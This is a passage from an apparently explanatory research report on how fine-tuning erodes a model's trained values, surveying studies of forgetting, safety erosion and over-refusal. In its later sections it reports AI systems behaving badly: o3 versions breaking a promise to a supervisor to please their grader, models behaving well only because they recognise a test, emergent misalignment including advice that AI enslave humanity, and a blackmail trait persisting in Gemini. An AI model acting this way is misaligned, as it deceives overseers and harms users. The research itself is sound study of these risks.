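KL divergence was a weaker predictor in these experiments. Its correlation with forgetting was 0.52, which squares to about 0.27. The squared value isn't directly comparable with 0.71, because it assumes a linear relationship and pools several models and tasks. Pooling matters because similar divergences could come with different amounts of forgetting on different tasks. One small Llama model lost 34.6 points at a divergence of 39 after training on general knowledge, but only 25.3 points at a divergence of 797 after training on the arithmetic game. Higher divergence could also come with less forgetting within a single task. A Qwen model trained on general knowledge lost 14.0 points at a divergence of 3.0 and 11.9 points at 9.2.

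Aiming at a nearby distribution is evidently not enough to prevent forgetting if the training overshoots. Chen and colleagues also trained models by supervision on correct answers that the original model had given. Those answers are a sample from the closest correct distribution, which was the best possible target in the digit experiment, yet the models forgot severely. They probably missed this target, since they learned from at most five answers to each question and may have fitted those answers too closely. After training to follow instructions, the small Llama model had a divergence of 52 with this method, against 2.6 with RL.

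With fresh answers generated at the start of each pass through the data, the models forgot little or nothing and learned as much as under ordinary supervision. This is an advantage of working in stages, but it comes from updating the examples as the model changes, not from the size of the stages.

RL can also cause forgetting. In a simulation by Chen and colleagues, the model began to forget under RL when the new target was far from anything it already did. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *RL Forgets! Towards Continual Policy Optimization*, trained a model on five recent image-and-text tasks in a row, including medical questions, navigation and financial charts. They suspected that the datasets in earlier tests were old enough for the models to have seen them already. The table shows average accuracy just after the model learned each task and again at the end of training.

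| Method | Just after learning | At the end | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 62.8% | 40.3% | 22.5 |
| GRPO (a common RL method) | 59.3% | 48.5% | 10.9 |
| GRPO with a KL penalty | 58.7% | 52.2% | 6.5 |
| GSPO (a newer RL method) | 70.1% | 55.9% | 14.1 |
| CPO (the researchers' own method) | 69.7% | 67.3% | 2.4 |

RL still lost less than supervised training, but its losses were considerable. *Simple Recipe Works* (2026) reports that robot-control models forgot little when trained with RL on one task after another, but did forget with supervised training. *Mechanistic origins of catastrophic forgetting* (2026) reports that RL preserved more of a language model's internal circuits than supervised training did, but the model learned the new task more slowly.

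### Anchoring to the wrong questions

A KL penalty has helped less than one might expect, given that it directly compares what each new version does with what an earlier one did. Chen and colleagues found that RL usually caused about as little forgetting without the penalty as with it. *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting in Visual Continual Learning with Reinforcement Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports only a modest effect. The penalty reduced forgetting in the table above, but across three model sizes it made learning worse without consistently improving the final results.

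Luo and colleagues argue that the usual penalty checks the wrong inputs. It compares the two versions on questions from the new task, while forgetting happens on the old ones. If D is the average KL divergence per token on old questions, with the old model writing the text up to each token, they prove that

change in old performance ≤ B√(HD/2)

where H is the maximum length of an answer in tokens and B is the range of possible rewards. No such guarantee follows from the divergence on new questions unless the new task closely resembles the old one. If developers retrain the dispatching network on timetables and penalise changes only in its answers about timetables, they could miss a large change in how it treats flooded roads.

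D must also be very small for the guarantee to be useful. With rewards between 0 and 1 and answers of up to 1,000 tokens, D would have to be at most 0.00002 to rule out a performance drop of more than 10 percentage points. A model may keep its performance at much higher values of D, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

CPO needs no old data. It protects the weights that moved most while the model learned earlier tasks, on the theory that those tasks are the most sensitive to them. It penalises the sum of the absolute changes in those weights. When the researchers penalised squared changes instead, final accuracy fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. Squaring greatly reduces the penalty on small changes. Moving one weight by 1 adds 1 to the penalty under either rule, but moving 100 weights by 0.01 each adds 1 under the absolute rule and only 0.01 under the squared rule. The researchers conclude that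 the squared penalty allowed many small changes that together caused forgetting.

CPO compares the weights only with their values at the end of the previous task. It protects a growing list of weights but doesn't tie them to their original values, so they could still drift over a long series of tasks. Elastic weight consolidation, by contrast, keeps a penalty for each earlier task.

### Can belief revision describe training?

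Aravanis proposes a formal link between training and the AGM model. In a network whose inputs and single output are all 0 or 1, each combination of inputs represents a situation, and the situations for which the network outputs 1 define a belief set. Each update to the weights then either changes the belief set or leaves it the same.

In one demonstration, a network with three binary inputs learned to output 1 when at least two of them were 1. It first output 1 for all eight input combinations, which in logical terms represents having no beliefs. It then output 1 for seven combinations, representing the belief that at least one input was 1, and then for six, representing the belief that the first or second was. Finally, it output 1 for only the correct four, representing the belief that at least two inputs were 1.

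Aravanis proves that under one condition, a lexicographic revision followed by a *moderate contraction* can reproduce every update in such a sequence. Moderate contraction, the counterpart of lexicographic revision for giving up a sentence, raises the standing of all situations in which that sentence is false. Both operations satisfy the Darwiche–Pearl postulates or their equivalents for contraction, so training can look like a series of belief changes that follow these rules.

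However, the theorem constructs the sentences for each revision and contraction from the network's next state, so it can describe an update only after the result is known. It also starts from a ranking that treats all situations outside the first belief set as equal, so the network has no prior priorities for an update to preserve. An earlier theorem by Aravanis shows that full meet revision and contraction can reproduce any update without the extra condition. Being able to describe training with AGM operations is therefore not evidence that training preserves anything.

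The condition requires that, as training proceeds, the network's disagreements with any later state can disappear but no new ones can arise. The answer to any given input can therefore change at most once. This rules out forgetting, because a network that learns a correct answer and later forgets it changes that answer twice. Aravanis observed the condition in the three-input network and in another that learned to tell 0 from 1 using 30 small images, but doesn't claim that training guarantees it. The condition would probably fail in a sequence of conflicting tasks.

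### What rational revision would require of a model

In *model editing*, researchers change a model's weights so that it gives a new answer to a particular prompt, such as a request for the name of a singer's latest album. They hope that related answers change appropriately while unrelated ones stay the same. In *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing*, Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) treat this as belief revision and identify twelve open problems.

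Several of these problems are familiar from the theory. If a model learns that Obama and Trudeau are compatriots, it could conclude that both are American, both Canadian or both something else, just as the news about the flooded road didn't determine which commitment to drop. Edits also normally come without a source, so the model can't judge whether to trust them. Developers want a model to accept their corrections but resist edits by people who want to remove its safeguards, and the usual tests of editing don't distinguish these two kinds of edit.

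Another problem is that a model may imitate many writers with different beliefs, and if it does, it is unclear whose beliefs an edit changes. Ordinary training also doesn't clearly teach a model to revise beliefs. The model learns to predict text from a fixed collection, and an edit that makes one answer more likely adds a few steps of the same kind of training. But Hase and colleagues cite evidence that models sometimes learn more from reliable sources, so models may have some ability to revise beliefs.

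To measure how far edits fall short, the researchers trained a language model from scratch on sentences about an artificial world with known regularities, such as where people had studied affecting their likely occupations. A Bayesian model of the same data gave the probabilities an ideal reasoner would assign after each edit. The edited language model's probabilities consistently differed from these, and its beliefs became inconsistent because the edits generalised poorly to related facts.

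Four assumptions of the AGM model therefore fail for neural networks.

It assumes explicit sentences. Aravanis can read sentences off a network with three inputs by listing all eight possible situations, but the network for small images has 100 inputs, which give about 10³⁰ situations. That list is too long to search for a commitment that an update removed.

Full meet revision assumes that a set of beliefs includes everything that follows from them, but editing a model may change one answer without changing the answers that follow from it. The dispatcher lost its commitment to truth under full meet revision because of derived sentences. A network can lose unrelated knowledge without such sentences, because two subjects with no logical connection can still depend on the same weights.

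It assumes that every revision succeeds, but training only moves the network toward the revision. Training may stop before the revision is complete, as it did with equally stiff springs, or it may teach the network the answer to one wording of a question but not another.

Finally, it assumes an agent that makes its own revisions. During training, the optimiser changes a network's weights regardless of what the network would have chosen. Even an agent that starts its own training run chooses only the examples, the reward and the settings, not the resulting weights. It can find out what it has lost only by testing the new version on the old questions.

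## Do a model's trained values survive further training?

A model's trained values often survive further training only in part, even when the new training is harmless and unrelated to values. How much the model loses depends on what it learns next and what the training keeps fixed. The answer also depends on how researchers measure the model's values, since they can't read them from the weights.

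### What the tests can detect

In the most common tests, researchers send a model harmful requests and count how often it complies. They also send harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill weeds, because a model that refused everything would get a perfect score on the harmful ones. These tests show whether a model refuses but not why. Most also use a fixed list of requests, so they don't show whether the model would comply if someone kept rewording a request.

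Other researchers ask models for their opinions, as Bhatia and colleagues did on 11 topics. GPT-4o labeled the stance of the answers, and two members of the team checked 100 of the labels and found 92% agreement. But a model's actions can differ from the views it expresses.

Tests of conduct give the model a simulated job in which, for example, it can finish its task only by breaking a promise. These tests come closer to what people care about, but a model may behave well only because it recognises the test. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) quotes models whose written reasoning shows them doing this. It also points out that a model that wants to help and a model that wants a high score behave identically as long as the scoring rewards help.

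### Three harmless tasks in six orders

Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026), in *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, trained two small chat models, Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, on three tasks in a row: completing code, summarising texts in German and answering science questions. In all six possible orders, training on the tasks alone left the model more likely to comply with harmful requests than before. On average, compliance rose from 52.1% to 68.7% for Mistral and from 5.8% to 33.5% for Llama.

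Llama's final compliance ranged from 19.6% to 52.1%, depending on the order in which it learned the same three tasks. Science questions raised its compliance only to 10.4% when they came first, but it ended at 47.7% on average when they came last. Training on another task could also lower compliance. In one order, Mistral's fell from 72.9% after two tasks to 57.9% after the third, which was code.

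Ruellan and Benavides-Prado then tested two ways to prevent the loss. Both mix the same 500 stored examples into the 5,000 examples for each task. The stored examples are 350 harmful requests paired with refusals and 150 harmless requests paired with helpful answers. In the first method, the model learns to reproduce the stored responses. In the second, it learns to match the scores that the original model gave to each possible next token in those responses. The table shows averages over three of the orders.

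| Training | Mistral complies with harmful requests | Mistral refuses harmless requests | Llama complies with harmful requests | Llama refuses harmless requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 52.1% | 13.0% | 5.8% | 72.4% |
| Tasks only | 69.6% | 3.9% | 38.3% | 11.1% |
| Tasks and sample responses | 1.0% | 66.4% | 1.2% | 77.2% |
| Tasks and original outputs | 46.7% | 18.1% | 4.9% | 74.9% |
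| Tasks and both | 7.1% | 60.5% | 1.4% | 72.3% |

Training on the tasks alone made the models refuse fewer requests of every kind, so they lost a general readiness to refuse rather than a specific ability to recognise harm. Llama, for example, went from refusing almost three quarters of the difficult harmless requests to refusing 11.1%, which most people would consider an improvement.

The sample responses cut Mistral's compliance with harmful requests by 51.1 points but raised its refusal of harmless ones by 53.4. Training on the tasks alone had raised harmful compliance by 17.5 points and lowered refusal of harmless requests by 9.1. The sample responses therefore moved Mistral much further from its original behavior than the forgetting they were meant to prevent. This is over-correction if the aim is to preserve values, though a developer who thinks the original Mistral was unsafe may welcome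 the drop in harmful compliance. The original model already refused the stored harmful requests, so training on the refusals pushed it beyond its starting point. The mix of requests in the sample also affects the result. In two orders, a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless requests lowered Mistral's refusal of harmless requests by 11 to 15 points and raised its harmful compliance by 1 to 6.

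Matching the original outputs, a form of anchoring, changed both of Mistral's figures by only about 5 points. It preserved the original models' faults along with their strengths, so Mistral still complied with almost half of the harmful requests and Llama still refused three quarters of the harmless ones. It may have worked better than the KL penalties described earlier because it compared the two versions of each model on requests that test safety rather than on questions from the new task.

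A developer who looked only at task scores would have noticed none of this. For instance, Mistral's code score ended between 53.2 and 54.1 under all four kinds of training.

Looking inside the network wouldn't have settled the matter either. Earlier research had found that a single direction in a model's internal activity largely controls refusal. Training Mistral to match the original outputs left this direction almost unchanged (a cosine similarity of 0.976 with the original), while training it on sample responses rotated the direction considerably (0.718). Yet only the model trained on sample responses hardly ever complied with harmful requests. When the researchers removed the refusal direction from Llama, the version trained to match the original outputs lost 71% of its refusals. The version trained on sample responses lost only 6%, because its refusals had come to depend on something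 else.

The models are small and the sequences are short. A third model, Gemma-2-9B, showed the same contrast between the two methods when tested in one order.

### Holding the weights or holding the conduct

In *Unforgotten Safety*, Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025) treat the loss of safety as ordinary forgetting and test six existing remedies for it. They first trained a Llama 2 model on 10,000 examples to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones. They then trained it on maths problems, film reviews or code. The table shows the share of harmful requests the model complied with afterwards, for plain training and three of the remedies.

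| Method | What it holds in place | Maths | Reviews | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | nothing | 66.0% | 6.2% | 46.4% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | important weights | 44.8% | 1.6% | 8.7% |
| Learning without forgetting | internal activity on the new task | 2.7% | 2.1% | 4.3% |
| Dark experience replay | outputs on stored safety examples | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% |

Dark experience replay, which Ruellan and Benavides-Prado used to match the original outputs, brought compliance close to zero here because the model it copied had just learned to refuse. Protecting the weights was the least reliable of the three remedies and cut the model's coding score from 20.7% to 8.5%. That fits the earlier finding that changes in a network's outputs predict forgetting better than changes in its weights.

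The comparison isn't quite even, because dark experience replay used 250 to 500 stored safety examples and the other two methods used none. Learning without forgetting did nearly as well without them, but only while the new data were mostly harmless. When a fifth of the maths data consisted of harmful requests with harmful answers, its compliance with harmful requests rose to 55.6%, compared with 3.5% for dark experience replay. But using stored examples also made the model refuse more harmless requests. When a tenth of the maths data was harmful, the model refused 14.4% of harmless requests with dark experience replay, 3.0% with learning without forgetting and 1.3% with plain fine-tuning.

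### Which stage of training sets the values

Developers usually train a chat model in stages, starting with *pretraining* on an enormous collection of text, followed by supervised fine-tuning on example answers and then *preference training*, in which the model learns to favour the better of two answers. Bhatia and colleagues found that the example answers largely set a model's stances and that preference training seldom changed those stances much.

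The example answers changed the models' values although nobody had chosen them for that purpose. In a dataset of real chatbot conversations, 72.3% of the relevant answers were neutral, and models trained on it became more neutral. In a dataset of artificial instructions, 67% of the relevant answers were supportive, and models trained on it became more supportive.

Stances survived preference training mainly because the preferred and rejected answers in the usual data differed in style or length but seldom in the position they took. However, one algorithm, SimPO, raised support for action on climate change by 0.27, more than the 0.15 by which the artificial instructions had raised support for immigration.

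The researchers then wrote pairs of answers that took opposite sides, and the effect of training on them depended on the algorithm. PPO, which penalises KL divergence from the model at the start of the stage, left support for immigration almost unchanged (changes of 0.00 and −0.02), though a weaker penalty allowed more drift. DPO strongly amplified a stance the model already favoured, but moved the model only part of the way towards the opposite stance. A model's values may therefore look fixed only because the training has not pushed against them.

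Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported a similar pattern in 2026. It gave the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning, then compared them with the released models, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. The two sets of models scored similarly on refusals, moral dilemmas and cheating at programming tasks. The team had not expected this and doesn't claim it holds for other model families.

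### When a narrow change spreads

Training a model on one subject can also change its values on unrelated ones. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. According to Nature Asia's Japanese summary of the study, the original model rarely wrote insecure code, while the retrained one did so more than 80% of the time. The summary also reports that the retrained model gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of unrelated questions, compared with 0% for the original. Some of these answers recommended that AI enslave humanity, and others contained violent advice. The researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

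Parikh's axiom would forbid such a change if code and the treatment of humanity are separate subjects, but the model may not separate them. *Emergent Misalignment*, an earlier paper on the same effect, found that it disappeared when the training examples gave an innocent reason for the insecure code, such as a class on computer security. So the change probably spread because of what the examples implied about an assistant that would give a user insecure code without saying so, not because of the code itself. As with Parikh's children at the movies, whether a change is local depends on how one divides up the subjects, and here training has already divided them in a way that nobody can inspect.

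*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that training on wrong advice about health, law, personal finance or car maintenance had the same effect as training on bad code, and that subtle errors did slightly more damage than obvious ones. The effect varies between models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) found that insecure code lowered alignment in all four model families it tested, but *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) cites an experiment in which one Qwen model showed no such effect. In that paper's own tests, models that were better aligned at the start tended to lose more alignment (a correlation of −0.60), although they may just have been more sensitive to fine-tuning of any kind.

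In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different learning schedules for the same narrow training. They found no convincing case in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and stayed better aligned overall. An untried schedule might still achieve this, but their result suggests that what a model learns matters more here than how fast it learns.

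Mixing good examples into harmful training data can hide the damage to a model's values. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) describes models trained on a mix of insecure code and helpful, honest and harmless answers. They looked aligned on the standard questions, whatever the proportions. But when the system prompt was about coding, they gave more misaligned answers the more insecure code they had been trained on. This happened with GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and DeepSeek-V3.1. A developer who relied on the standard questions would have concluded that the original values had survived.

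### Falling back to older behaviour

*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) treats the same effect as erosion, in which the model loses its safety training and reverts to earlier behavior instead of acquiring new values. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (2024) calls this tendency to revert *elasticity*. It compares training an earlier version of a model on data from the next stage with training a later version on data from the stage before. Going back produced a lower training loss than going forward for every model and dataset tested.

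The proposed explanation is that a model learns from far more text in pretraining than in safety training, so it tends to revert toward the pretraining distribution. Nothing in later training refers to the pretraining data, but an adjustment that took little data to make may also take little to undo.

Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, looked for the examples that cause the return toward the pretrained model. From 15,000 harmless instructions, they chose the 3,000 with the largest gradients, meaning those that would change the weights most. They compared these with 3,000 from the middle of the range and 3,000 chosen at random. A Qwen model that originally complied with 2.1% of harmful requests complied with 18.4% after training on the large-gradient set, 5.8% after the middle set and 12.7% after the random set. The large-gradient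 set also left it closer to the pretrained model than the middle set did (a KL divergence of 0.14 against 0.18) and further from the aligned one (0.25 against 0.17). The differences are modest, but a Llama model showed the same pattern. Many of the large-gradient examples had very short answers, unlike the long ones that chat models learn to give, so the mismatch in format may cause much of the harm.

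The researchers then trained models on four tasks in a row. The figures below are the average share of harmful requests the Qwen model complied with over the sequence.

| Method | Harmful compliance |
|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | 36.7% |
| KL penalty | 33.5% |
| A cap on the size of each step | 31.2% |
| Random choice of examples | 31.1% |
| Elastic weight consolidation | 17.4% |
| Examples with middling gradients | 10.2% |

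Capping the size of each step helped no more than choosing examples at random. This is some of the most direct evidence that smaller steps alone don't preserve values.

Bach and colleagues give a reason why small steps might be safer. Earlier work found that an aligned model sits in a *safety basin*, a region of possible weights within which it stays safe, and that safety collapses suddenly at the edge. One large step could carry the model over the edge, while many small ones might stay inside. But small steps in the same direction will eventually cross it. Because the edge is sharp, refusal tests may show nothing wrong until the last step before the collapse, so even regular comparisons with the original model could give little warning.

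If models revert in this way, they keep their oldest tendencies and lose newer ones. Natural revision is similar, since an agent that follows it gives up its newest message first. Whether reverting counts as preserving values depends on which version of the model one treats as the original. Developers usually mean the model after safety training, and elasticity makes that version harder to preserve.

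### A disposition that grew during training

Højmark and colleagues studied a change that involved no forgetting. They examined whether reinforcement learning makes a model care more about its *grader*, the automated process that scores its answers, than about what its developers want. They used versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one training run that focused on abilities and included no safety training.

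A model that serves its developers usually behaves like one that serves its grader. To tell them apart, the researchers made the developers and the grader want different things. They trained two copies of each version on invented memos, articles and transcripts. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task by any means and a company leadership that insists on honesty. The other copy's documents swapped these preferences. Each copy then did a coding task in which it had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but could finish only by using that tool.

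| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task done | Broke it when the grader wanted honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version was more honest than the early one when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty. A test under that condition alone would have shown an improvement, even though the model's honesty had come to depend much more on what it believed the grader rewarded.

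The researchers found the same trend in trivial matters, such as whether to write code with single or double quotation marks. Across four versions and 14 coding tests, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users, the company's leadership or European law. Their choices changed much less when two of those three conflicted with each other, so later versions were not simply more responsive to whatever the documents described.

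This is drift in the sense used throughout this report, and many small updates produced it. However, the evidence comes from a single training run, mostly on short programming tasks. The invented documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. The finding is compatible with Google DeepMind's, where reinforcement learning made little difference, because Gemini is a different family of models and the tests on it measured conduct without changing what the models believed about their graders.

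### Training a successor

Developers can also train a new model to replace the old one instead of training the old one further. The old values must then be passed on to the new model, usually through the old model's outputs or a written description of those values.

A model's outputs can pass on traits to another model even when no one can see those traits in the outputs. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) had a "teacher" model that preferred owls write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers came to prefer owls too. The 2026 version in *Nature*, *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, reports that this happened even after the researchers filtered out references to the trait, and that broad misalignment could spread the same way.

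In the 2025 experiments, the effect occurred only when teacher and student came from the same base model. A successor built on the same base could therefore inherit values that nobody wrote down or noticed, while one built on a different base would learn only what the outputs' content conveys. Later results make this distinction less clear. *Subliminal Learning Across Models* describes using ordinary-looking text, instead of numbers, to transfer a favourable attitude to Catholicism, New York City or Ronald Reagan between model families. According to a summary by the DAIR Academy, the *Nature* version adds evidence of transfer between small image-recognition networks that started from different weights.

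It is also unclear how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that saves compute by training a small addition to the weights. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't disclose how its fine-tuning service works. Nature Asia notes that the traits in the original study were mostly simple, such as a favourite animal or tree. A tendency to put safety above promises only when the two conflict might not transfer as easily.

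A related problem is that an old model's faults can persist in its successor even when developers try to remove them. Google DeepMind found that removing bad examples from the fine-tuning data often worked surprisingly poorly. Its team examined three traits that persisted in Gemini (negative emotion, confusion about dates, and blackmail in a highly contrived test) and considered seven possible explanations.

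In principle, a written description avoids passing on unnoticed habits. Google DeepMind tried this with Gemini 3 Flash, training it on documents saying that Gemini has certain traits, then on invented chats in which Gemini shows them. The chats instilled the traits robustly, and the model showed them even in situations unlike those in the training data.

Training a successor on a model's past decisions is likely to lose different things than training it on a statement of the model's values. Suppose the delivery dispatcher's owner replaces it with a model trained on the dispatcher's past decisions. The successor may copy the dispatcher's caution about icy roads, but also its habit of serving customers who complain first. If the successor learns instead from the statement "keep promises, do not harm bystanders, tell the truth", the favouritism will probably disappear, but the caution may too,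 because nobody thought to write it down.

### Comparisons under equal conditions

The fairest comparison of methods is between sample responses and original outputs. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado gave both the same stored examples and the same number of updates, and ran the tasks alone through the same procedure as a control. But none of these studies starts from one model and compares updating it in a series of steps, training a successor on its outputs, and training a successor on a written statement. Such a comparison would need equal data and computing power for each route, tests of both kinds of refusal, and a test like Højmark and colleagues' to check the reasons behind good conduct.

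Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's figures allow a rough comparison between one round of training and several, although they didn't design their experiments for this purpose. In two of their six task orders, the models trained on code first, with 5,000 examples in a single round. In a separate experiment, they trained the same models on 5,000 examples from the same code dataset in three successive rounds.

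| Model | Rise in harmful compliance after one round | After three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 7.1 points | 17.5 points |
| Llama | 24.6 points | 22.9 points |

Splitting the training into three rounds made no real difference for Llama and more than doubled the damage for Mistral. With 240 test requests, Llama's gap of about 2 points could easily be chance, while Mistral's gap of about 10 probably isn't. The number of rounds wasn't the only difference, because each round began with a new set of LoRA weights, and the three-round experiment used only one random seed. This evidence is limited, but it doesn't suggest that values survive better when the same training is split into rounds.
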